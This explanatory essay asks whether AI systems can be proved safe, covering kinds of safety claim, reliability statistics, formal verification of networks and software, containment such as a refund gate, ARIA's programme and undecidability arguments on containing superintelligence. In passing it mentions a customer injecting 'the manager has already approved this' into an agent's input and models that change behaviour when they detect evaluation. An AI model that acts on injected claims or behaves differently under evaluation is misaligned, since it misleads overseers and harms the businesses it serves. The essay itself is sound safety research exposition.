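# Can complex AI systems be proved safe, and what does evidence of containment show instead?

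## Four different claims behind the word "safe"

Safety assurance is the part of engineering that gives reasons to believe a system will not do harm. Engineers developed many of its methods for aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Researchers and regulators now try to apply them to artificial intelligence, both to models that learn their behaviour from data and to agents, which act through tools or accounts rather than only producing text. The question of whether anyone can prove such a system safe has no single answer, because "safe" stands for several different claims, and evidence that settles one may be worthless for another.

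Specialists have the same trouble. In February 2025, researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania for a workshop backed by the US National Science Foundation to draw up a research agenda. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), acknowledges that safety has no single concise definition. The participants' examples included a car that never exceeds the speed limit, which is a rule without exceptions; a count of miles driven without an accident, which is a track record; and the avoidance of catastrophic failures, which concerns how bad a failure would be.

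### A refund agent

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent answer complaints and grant refunds. Each refund may be up to $500, and the company as a whole may refund no more than $20,000 a day. A small payment program, separate from the agent, stands between it and the bank and refuses any payment that would break either limit. The agent handles about 3,000 requests a month. Someone at the company now reports that the arrangement is safe, which might mean any of four things:

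1. The daily total can never exceed $20,000. This is a universal claim: it covers every day and every sequence of requests, including those that nobody has thought of.
2. The agent grants a wrongful refund, one that company policy does not allow, on fewer than one request in 1,000. This is a rate claim.
3. The next month will pass without a wrongful refund. This is a finite-period claim.
4. If the agent goes wrong, the company loses at most $20,000 a day. This is a consequence claim.

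The universal claim can hold even when the agent makes terrible decisions. An agent that paid $500 to every fraudster who wrote in would reach the limit after forty payments each day, so the total would never pass $20,000. The consequence claim might well hold too, even though the company would lose $600,000 a month. Without the payment program, an agent could break the cap while making only correct refunds. If the company recalled a faulty heater and fifty customers asked on one morning for the $500 it owed each of them, the agent would pay out $25,000.

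An agent can have a failure rate below one in 1,000 and still be unlikely to have a clean month, meaning one without failures. If the rate is just under one in 1,000 and the requests are independent, the chance of a clean month at 3,000 requests is about 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5 percent. A clean month does not establish a low rate either, since an agent that fails ten times as often has a 60 percent chance of getting through a slack month of fifty requests without a failure. Neither a low rate nor a clean month limits the size of a failure. Without the payment program, a fault that appears once in a million requests could still set off a loop that refunds every customer on file.

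The universal claim is about a sum that the payment program computes, whereas the consequence claim is about everything the company can lose. If an agent emails one customer's card details to another, or promises in writing a free replacement that the company must then honour, it causes a loss that never enters the refund total. Inferring the consequence claim from the universal claim therefore requires the further premise that the agent can do damage only through refunds, and inspecting the payment program cannot establish that premise. The consequence claim doesn't imply the universal claim either. If an insurer covers every loss above $20,000 a day, the consequence claim can be true of a company whose cap does not work at all.

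### The working vocabulary

Several of the terms come from military engineering. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines a mishap as an event or chain of events that unintentionally kills, injures or sickens people, damages property or harms the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. For the refund agent, one hazard is that the model receives customers' messages in the same stream of text as the company's instructions, so a customer can write "the manager has already approved this" and perhaps get a refund.

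Agencies define "mishap" differently. The Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024) compares their definitions. Based on cost alone, the Department of Defense puts an event in its most serious class at $2.5 million of damage and NASA at $2 million, while the Federal Aviation Administration's newer launch rules count the malfunction of a safety-critical system as a mishap even if it damages nothing. For AI, the useful definition is broad. A mishap is any event of the kind that the safety claim rules out. Each of the four claims therefore has its own kind of mishap, such as a day over the cap, a wrongful refund or a loss above $20,000.

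The daily cap limits the total loss only if someone notices the fault and switches the agent off. On its military severity scale, the Department of Defense classifies a loss under $100,000 as "negligible", and the agent's worst day falls well within that band. But five such days would reach the next band, fifty would reach "critical" at $1 million, and five hundred would reach "catastrophic" at $10 million, which also includes deaths.

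A specification states exactly what a system must or must not do, for instance that refunds must total no more than $20,000 per calendar day. A proof derives a specification from stated assumptions and holds for every case they cover. A proof of the refund cap would concern the payment program and could leave out the agent's reasoning. A test runs the system on a demand, which is one occasion when the system has to act, and checks the result. Containment limits what a system can reach or affect, however the system behaves. The payment program is containment, but an instruction telling the agent to stop at $20,000 is not, because the agent may fail to follow it.

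Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification is the right one. Suppose a team completely verifies the payment program against the calendar-day rule. The agent could still pay out $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after, and the program would meet its specification. If the owners wanted no more than $20,000 to leave in any 24-hour period, the specification is wrong, and more verification against it will not reveal the error.

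### How often, and how sure

A failure rate is a property of the system in use. Confidence is how sure the evidence entitles an assessor to be that a claim about the rate is true. In *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (2007), Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher at City University in London, showed how easily the two are confused. If a system has met 4,602 demands without failure, an assessor can be 99 percent confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. For the same system and record, the assessor can be 90 percent confident that the rate is below one in 2,000, and 50 percent confident that it is below about one in 6,700. An assessor can claim any rate, however small, at some level of confidence. Littlewood asked the audience whether they would fly in a plane whose regulator was 0.1 percent confident that the flight software had reached its required rate.

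In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) treat an assessor's remaining doubt about a safety claim as a second kind of uncertainty, about the assessment rather than the system, and calculate how much it can raise the probability of failure. If an assessor is 99 percent sure that the probability of failure on demand is below one in 1,000 and will commit to nothing more, there could still be a 1 percent chance that the system fails on every demand. The assessor's probability of failure on the next demand can then be as high as 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 1.1 percent. This is about eleven times the claimed limit, and almost all of it comes from the doubt.

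The effect also appears outside worst cases. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts to judge a safety-critical system. Three had grave doubts. The other nine were about 90 percent confident that it failed on fewer than one demand in 100, yet their beliefs implied an average failure rate of one in 100. In a later paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) examine not only probability but also whether the argument is logically sound, how it stands up to deliberate challenge, and which risks remain.

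### Why a general-purpose model is harder

The refund agent is an easy case because the harm from its worst action can be measured in money, its job is narrow, and a short program can check what matters most. A general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, lacks most of these advantages.

Training a complex AI system adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good enough, so it does not produce a list of rules that an engineer could compare with a design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how models acquire capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably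 predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

A safety proof also needs a precise statement of what is to be proved. *Science of Safe AI*, written by workshop participants, says that formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because such properties usually have no mathematical form. "Wrongful refund" is one such property, since it may depend on whether the parcel really arrived broken, and "harmful answer" is much harder to formalize.

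Open-ended use causes a different problem, mainly for the rate claim. A rate is defined over some population of demands. A refund desk has a fairly stable population of demands, but a model that people use for both tax advice and chemistry has no settled one. The harm done by the same act also varies with the setting. In the workshop's example, a robot spilling water matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

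Finally, some harms can't be capped in dollars. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons, as Machine Herald (2026) quotes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Unlike a payment, which a bank can sometimes recall, a working recipe can't be recalled once it has spread, and a program that adds up dollars would not have stopped it. The consequence claim is the easiest of the four to support for the refund agent, but it may be impossible to support for dangerous knowledge, where any assurance would then have to come from the other three.

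### The statistical and the perfectionist views

Engineers disagreed about which of these claims to ask for long before there were language models to assess. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extreme positions. The "statistical" approach is to run the software under realistic conditions, count failures and infer a rate. The "perfectionist" approach is to use reviews, careful methods and formal proofs to become confident that the software contains no relevant defects.

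Each side had a fair complaint about the other. Statistical estimates depend on test inputs resembling real use, which is hard to judge. Perfection is never certain, because rigorously checked programs have turned out to contain bugs, and a correct proof applies to an abstract description, not a physical computer serving actual users. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define perfection as software never failing in a specific operating environment, and accept that one can only assign a probability to it.

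Once perfection has a probability, the two views fit into one formula. Let q be the probability that the software has no relevant fault, and p the probability that it fails on a demand if it does have one. Then, for n independent demands,

P(no failure in n demands) = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ.

Perfectionists try to show that q is close to 1, while statisticians try to show that p is close to 0. As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays constant. Bertolino and Strigini applied this to three hypothetical systems, assuming no chance of perfection (q = 0). The entries are probabilities of completing the whole period without a failure.

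| System and number of demands | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant protection system, 60 | 0.94 | 0.99994 | 0.999994 | 0.99999994 |
| Flight-critical system, whole airliner fleet, 3.6 million | about 0 | 0.027 | 0.698 | 0.9964 |
| Critical system in a car model, 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.05 |

A modestly low failure rate is enough for the reactor. For the airliner, even one failure in 10 million flights leaves a 30 percent chance of at least one failure over the life of the fleet. A 90 percent probability that the software has no dangerous fault would keep that chance below 10 percent for any number of flights. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) argues that this reasoning explains how software certification works in commercial aviation,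 with paperwork and reviews raising q and failure-free flights limiting how high p can be.

Software with a high q still needs testing, because q doesn't measure how the software will behave if it turns out to be faulty. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system went into service with a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and Bertolino and Strigini note that a single realistic test is enough to reveal a fault of that kind. A system can also have many faults and still be reliable. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the known faults each appeared, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. The systems contained many thousands of such faults and worked acceptably.

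A claim of perfection can be believable for a very simple program. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a very short one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and that its makers have checked with great effort. The refund company's payment program is close to this, since it adds up amounts and compares the sum with 20,000, but the agent is far more complex.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to use both kinds of evidence on one system. Their model was the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where two separate systems can each shut down the reactor. The primary system ran on about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it could plausibly be called perfect, and its target was a failure rate no worse than one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and simple enough to be "possibly perfect".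 If the complex system fails on a random demand with probability a, and the simple one is imperfect with probability b, then both fail on that demand with probability at most a × b, because a perfect backup never fails and an imperfect one can at worst fail whenever the main system does. This multiplication doesn't work for two systems that are merely reliable, because a demand that defeats one is more likely to defeat the other.

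By the same reasoning, if the refund agent tried to break the cap on one request in 1,000 and the payment program had a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the agent would break the cap on at most one request in 100,000. This figure assumes that someone knows both numbers, and it covers only the cap. The payment program cannot distinguish a wrongful refund from a proper one, so it does not help support the rate claim or the finite-period claim.

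Recent papers continue both lines of thought. On the statistical side, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) studies what an assessor may conclude from the operating record of a self-driving car's software. Under some of the assumptions it examines, no finite amount of failure-free operation can restore 95 percent confidence after a single failure. On the perfectionist side, *AI for software engineering* (2025) returns to a remark that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made in 1970. If each of N modules is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole program is correct with probability pᴺ, so a program of 5,000 modules at 0.999 each has less than a 1 percent chance of being entirely correct. The paper proposes letting AI produce the program, specifying in a formal language what the program must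 do, and using verification tools to determine whether it does.

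## What a mathematical proof of safety consists of

Anyone who wants to prove a system safe must first write down exactly what is to be proved and under which assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out what this would require for AI. In the paper, "guaranteed safe AI" means any system that comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety. That guarantee is built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

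### The three parts

The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings. A rule about outputs alone, such as "never approve more than $500", can be checked without one. A rule about outcomes, such as "never cause an injury", requires a world model to connect the system's outputs to their effects. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the model can't be exact, it should allow everything that could happen, even if it also allows some things that could not. A system that is safe in all of these cases is safe in the real ones. The same approach works for people, whom nobody can model accurately. The world model can let a person take any of a large set of actions, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever one the person takes.

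The specification defines which effects are acceptable, in terms of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything that humans might want in every context. The refund cap from the retailer's example belongs at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize. A ban on harmful advice from a chatbot would need a world model detailed enough to show what happens to the person who follows the advice. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network.

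The verifier produces a certificate that other people can check. At best, this is a proof that the specification holds for every input, relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker, probabilistic guarantees. For example, a verifier might prove that the refund agent grants a wrongful refund on at most one request in 1,000, given a stated distribution of requests. Such a bound is "sound" if the true probability, within the model, can never exceed it. A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever is weaker still. After any finite time it may have missed an input that violates the specification, so they count it as a strong guarantee only if it comes with a formula for how much remains unsearched. They rank ordinary testing, including attacks by hired experts, lower.

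For a self-driving car, their example of a specification is a ranked set of rules for lawful and safe driving. The world model would cover the rest of the car, the road, the weather, and the behaviour of drivers and pedestrians, much of it as probabilities learned from data. Because the model will sometimes be wrong, a monitor in the car would check its assumptions during the drive and switch to a simpler backup system when they fail.

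A guarantee can account for doubt about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the retailer's model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong on any given day, perhaps because someone has opened a second route to the bank. A cap proved within the model then holds for a year with probability at least 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 96 percent.

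Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for a safety proof. They reply that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The second reply is weaker, because a plan can succeed if the planner understands one route to the goal, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route.

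### A proof of the refund cap

The retailer's payment program, the gate between the agent and the bank, is simple enough for a complete proof. It approves a refund r only if r is at most 500 and the day's running total plus r is at most 20,000. The specification is that the running total never exceeds 20,000. The world model consists of three assumptions: the total starts at zero each midnight, the gate handles one request at a time, and no refund leaves the company except through the gate.

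Let S₀ be the total at midnight and Sₖ the total after k requests. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at midnight and that no request can make it false.

- **Start.** S₀ = 0, which is at most 20,000.
- **Step.** Suppose that Sₖ is at most 20,000 and that the agent now requests a refund r. If the gate refuses, the total stays the same, so Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ≤ 20,000. If the gate approves, it has already checked that Sₖ + r ≤ 20,000, and Sₖ + r is the new total.

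The total therefore stays within the cap after any number of requests. If the total is $19,800 and the agent requests $300, the gate refuses. If the agent then requests $200, the gate approves it, the total reaches $20,000, and no further refund can go out that day. This argument doesn't use the $500 limit, which supports a separate claim about the size of each refund.

Two short cases cover more situations than anyone could test. Just forty refund requests, each for a whole-dollar amount from 1 to 500, can form about 10¹⁰⁸ different sequences.

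The proof does not refer to the agent. The letter r stands for any amount, whether it comes from a careful model, a confused one or a criminal who has taken control of the agent. The proof would still hold if the company replaced the agent, but the company would need a new proof if it rewrote the gate. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that a guarantee can hold for an AI system that nobody can interpret, as long as the verifier and the world model together establish that the specification is met. To prove that the refunds are also correct, the company would have to prove something about the agent's decisions, and therefore about a learned network.

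### Proving something about a learned network

A trained network is a mathematical function, so people can prove things about it directly. They choose a set of inputs and a property the output should have, then try to show that every input in the set produces an output with that property. Most verification tools search for a counterexample, and the property is proved if they show that none exists.

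Take a tiny network with one input x and two internal units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), output = h₁ + h₂.

The function max(0, z), the "ReLU" of machine learning, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that x is a sensor reading between 0.9 and 1.1, and that the specification requires the output to stay below 1.25. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes the whole range of x through the network at once:

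- 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁.
- 1 − x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1.
- The output therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.3.

The true range is narrower, from 0.9 to 1.2. When x is at most 1, the output is (2x − 1) + (1 − x), which equals x and runs from 0.9 to 1. When x is above 1, h₂ is zero and the output is 2x − 1, which rises to 1.2. The specification is true, but the interval method can't prove it and returns "unknown", because its upper bound of 1.3 exceeds the limit of 1.25. The method is still sound because its range always contains the true range, so it never certifies a false property.

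The slack arises because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. An output of 1.3 would require h₁ = 1.2 and h₂ = 0.1 at the same input, but the first occurs only at x = 1.1 and the second only at x = 0.9.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe two remedies. One, used by a method called CROWN, is to pass linear formulas in x through the network instead of numbers. Over this range h₂ is at most 0.55 − 0.5x, so the output is at most (2x − 1) + (0.55 − 0.5x) = 1.5x − 0.45, which is at most 1.2. h₂ is also at least 1 − x, so the output is at least (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, which is at least 0.9. In this small case, these bounds give the exact range of the output, 0.9 to 1.2.

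The other remedy is to split the problem. For x between 0.9 and 1, plain intervals give an output between 0.8 and 1.1, and for x between 1 and 1.1 they give 1 to 1.2. The output stays below 1.25 in both halves, which completes the proof. But each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, and fifty such units can produce more than a quadrillion. The general problem is NP-complete, a class of problems for which no known method stays fast in the worst case.

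Slack also compounds from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds those two results together. The answer is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic returns −4 to 4 because it ignores the fact that the sum and difference depend on the same inputs. If the same pair of layers is repeated ten times, the computed range is 1,024 times too wide. They found the same effect in networks that read handwritten digits, when they saved memory by using plain intervals in parts of a tighter calculation. The bounds hardly changed with two layers, but they were off by as much as 5.6 with four layers and 792 with six.

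Even the better methods accumulate slack. According to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026), this happens because the tool encloses the possible values at each layer in a simpler, larger shape, and then approximates each bend in the function with a straight line.

### How large a network, and which properties

An annual competition measures the tools' progress. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of problems. The largest network, an image classifier named VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The problems for it range from changes to a single pixel to small changes across all 150,528 input values. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition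 (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the next round, in Lisbon, still measured success by scalability and speed.

The size of VGGNet16 overstates what the tools can do, because the difficulty of a proof also depends on the network's design and on how many inputs may vary. Large language models, which have many billions of parameters, use a design called the transformer. One set of problems in the 2025 competition was devoted to transformers. It used two image classifiers of about 70,000 parameters each, roughly 2,000 times fewer than VGGNet16. Their makers had kept them to two or three layers so that the tools might succeed, and the classifiers labeled only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Two other sets included larger transformers but let only four or five inputs vary, compared with 3,072 for these classifiers.

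Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs takes up about 4 gigabytes before the tool computes any bounds. They spread a network's parameters over two graphics processors, which cut peak memory by more than a third in some tests, and completed a proof for one of the competition's larger image classifiers.

Most of the properties are modest. The most common is local robustness, which means that if a network labels a photograph "cat", it must give the same label to every image that differs only slightly from it. For the two transformer classifiers, "slightly" meant that each colour value could change by one step out of 255. A proof of this covers an enormous number of images, but they are all close to one photograph, and the proof does not show whether "cat" was the right label. Other problems in the competition are closer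 to engineering, such as checking whether a collision-avoidance network for aircraft gives acceptable advice over whole ranges of positions and speeds, whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within the limits of the lines, and whether a controller brings a drone back to a stable state. These properties can be specified because a few measured quantities, such as speed or voltage, define what is acceptable.

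The range of possible inputs makes it hard to prove a language model safe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that any verifier that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens. This result does not apply to tools that look inside the network. The interval method above, for example, covered infinitely many values of x in three lines, but it relied on those values forming a simple range, and the messages that a customer might write do not form one.

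### What full verification has achieved for ordinary software

The strongest results concern programs that people wrote by hand. The best known of these programs is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps other programs apart and controls what each can access. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the code behaves exactly as its specification requires. The proof also rules out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs covered the confidentiality and integrity of data, and showed that the machine code matches the original program, so users don't have to trust the compiler that translates the program into machine code.

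*Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, gives figures for the kernel's first proof. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof itself ran to 200,000 lines, and the whole project, including new tools, took about 25 person-years. The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them during verification. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the cost of the seL4 work at about $350 per line, compared with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line, cited by Trustworthy Systems, for a demanding conventional certification that gives less assurance.

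The seL4 project lists the hardware, the start-up code and a few other low-level parts as assumptions that its proof does not cover, so reviewers should focus on them.

Other verified programs have needed very different amounts of work. The figures below come from Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, except for the line counts of CompCert, a compiler, which come from *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). The seL4 proof is longer than it was in 2009 because the team added features and proved more properties. The 13 person-years for seL4 cover design, coding and proof, but not the nine more the team spent on tools.

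| Verified program | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 |
| CompCert compiler | 10,000, including definitions of the languages | 32,000 | 3 |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| RockSalt sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | under 2 |

Fisher and colleagues suggest that CompCert took less work to verify than seL4 partly because its specification is short. A correct compiler produces a program that behaves like the original, whereas nobody can state concisely what a correct kernel does. A compiler also consists of separate stages, so CompCert's developers could verify them one at a time. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, measurements of large proofs show that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement. On that pattern, a specification ten times as long would need a proof a hundred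 times as long. Changes to verified software also take work. After the seL4 team added one new feature to the kernel, repairing the proofs took about a person-year.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested whether such proofs help against real attackers. Its HACMS programme began by giving professional hackers six weeks with a set of vehicles and their source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took over a quadcopter in flight after crashing its operator's computer. Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, using languages and tools designed for proof. They proved that it handles memory safely, that it ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that every valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually takes effect. The hackers tried again for six weeks and failed to get in.

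In the next phase the researchers installed seL4 on the quadcopter and on a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The kernel separated the flight-critical software from an ordinary Linux system, which on the quadcopter ran the camera. This time the hackers received full administrator rights on the Linux side. They attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying and wrecked the camera software, but could not disturb the flight. In the last phase the team added a verified "geofence", a monitor that overrides any command that would take the aircraft out of its permitted area. The geofence restricts the aircraft's position as the refund gate restricts refunds, and neither proof assumes that the rest of the software can be trusted.

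The proofs covered every message, provided that the hardware was correct and that attackers never touched the vehicle. The attacks were limited to what one team could think of in six weeks, but because they took place on real machines, they could expose a bad assumption about the software's surroundings. Neither the proofs nor the attacks involved anything like a language model. HACMS succeeded by choosing small, critical components to verify and leaving the camera software unverified.

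### When finding proofs became cheap

Most of the effort in these projects went into finding proofs, and in 2026 AI made that much easier. An AI system writes a proof in a formal language, such as Lean or Isabelle, in which every step must follow a fixed rule. A small program, the trusted kernel of the proof checker, then examines each step. If a step fails, the AI gets the error and tries again. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects a faulty step whoever wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. An AI also can't easily game the checker, because a proof must cover every case, whereas a program can pass a set of tests by handling only those tests.

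A proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem states the property that people need. Suppose an AI produces a flawless proof that the gate never approves a refund above $500. The checker accepts it, and the manager files it as proof of the daily cap, even though the theorem limits only each refund and not the day's total. An auditor could have skipped the proof but would still have needed to read the theorem. As Ammann (May 2026) writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The seL4 project similarly advises people who worry about its proof to worry instead about the assumptions, which are much more likely to cause trouble.

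AI can also search for certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find and easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If an engineer can find such a quantity for a controlled system and show that it keeps falling, this proves the system is stable without tracing every path it could take. Ammann expects trained networks to propose certificates for systems that are too complicated for people to analyse by hand, such as a power grid controlled by another network. This could extend proof to some learned systems, but it does not help where nobody can write down the property to certify, as with harmful advice.

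### The Safeguarded AI programme

The programme that Ammann now directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began under David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its plans have changed as it revised its view of what proof could do for AI. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme set out to demonstrate that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million and names energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the intended uses. ARIA planned to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine learning for the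 gatekeeper.

ARIA never made that award, as it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive without it. ARIA turned instead to the tools that AI systems would use to write and check proofs. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

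In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirmed the transfer of the £18 million to tools and gave a second reason for it, which was that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by having fleets of AI agents build and verify critical systems, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will then attack the software, much as DARPA arranged.

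The main object of proof has therefore shifted from a powerful AI's actions in the world, the central ambition in 2024, to the things that AI produces, chiefly software, by 2026. Ammann's plan still includes control systems that contain networks. Software is easier to prove things about because it has a precise meaning and engineers have decades of practice in specifying it. A verified firewall would also be useful against any attacker, including an AI, but verifying it would not show whether the agents that wrote it are safe to use for anything else. How much the programme can gain from AI agents still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, which Ammann lists as an open question.

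A broader group of researchers reached a similar view of what proof can currently do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an April 2025 meeting, describes formal verification as a 100 percent guarantee under specified assumptions. It also concludes that current models and methods do not allow strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the July 2026 edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers include Casper and Mindermann (2026). It repeats that conclusion almost word for word and adds that the methods are neither common nor practical for frontier AI. The 2025 edition had a separate section on "guaranteed safety by design", which the 2026 edition reduces to a few lines.

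Both editions name more promising targets for proof: the code that AI writes, the software around a model, and the measures that contain it. The refund gate is one such target. The judgement about frontier systems applies to the models and methods of the time, and does not settle whether better methods could succeed. Some people argue that none ever could, because of undecidability, the result that no program can answer every question about what other programs will do.

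## Whether proof is impossible in principle

The case that nobody could ever prove an advanced AI safe starts from results of the 1930s about the limits of computation. It runs as follows:

1. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop.
2. Anyone with a perfect safety checker for all programs could use it to determine exactly that.
3. So there is no perfect safety checker for all programs.
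4. A sufficiently advanced AI can run any program.
5. So nobody can prove that a sufficiently advanced AI is safe.

The first three statements are established mathematics. The problem is the inference from a limit on checkers to a conclusion about one particular system.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Suppose one did, called H. A programmer could then write a program G that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H answers "stops", G loops forever. If H answers "runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own text, H's answer about G is therefore wrong either way. A question that no program can answer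 correctly in every case is called undecidable.

Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no amount of waiting confirms that a program will never stop. Likewise, a forbidden payment proves that a program has violated a safety rule, but a program that has made none so far may make one at the next step.

For any program T and input I, we can write a new program with direct access to the retailer's bank that runs T on I in isolation and then pays out $25,000. The new program breaks the daily cap of $20,000 if and only if T stops. A checker that could tell for every program whether it ever breaks the cap would therefore solve the halting problem.

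In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never breaking the cap. His result does not cover properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

### From every program to one AI

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the argument to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They define containment as blocking the AI whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether the AI's program R will do harm when the state of the world is D. They construct a program, HaltHarm, that runs a program T on an input I and then harms humans. It reaches the harmful step only if T halts, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem.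 For the theorem to apply to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program on any input and that its language includes an operation that harms humans.

They prove that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every R and every D. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that this doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

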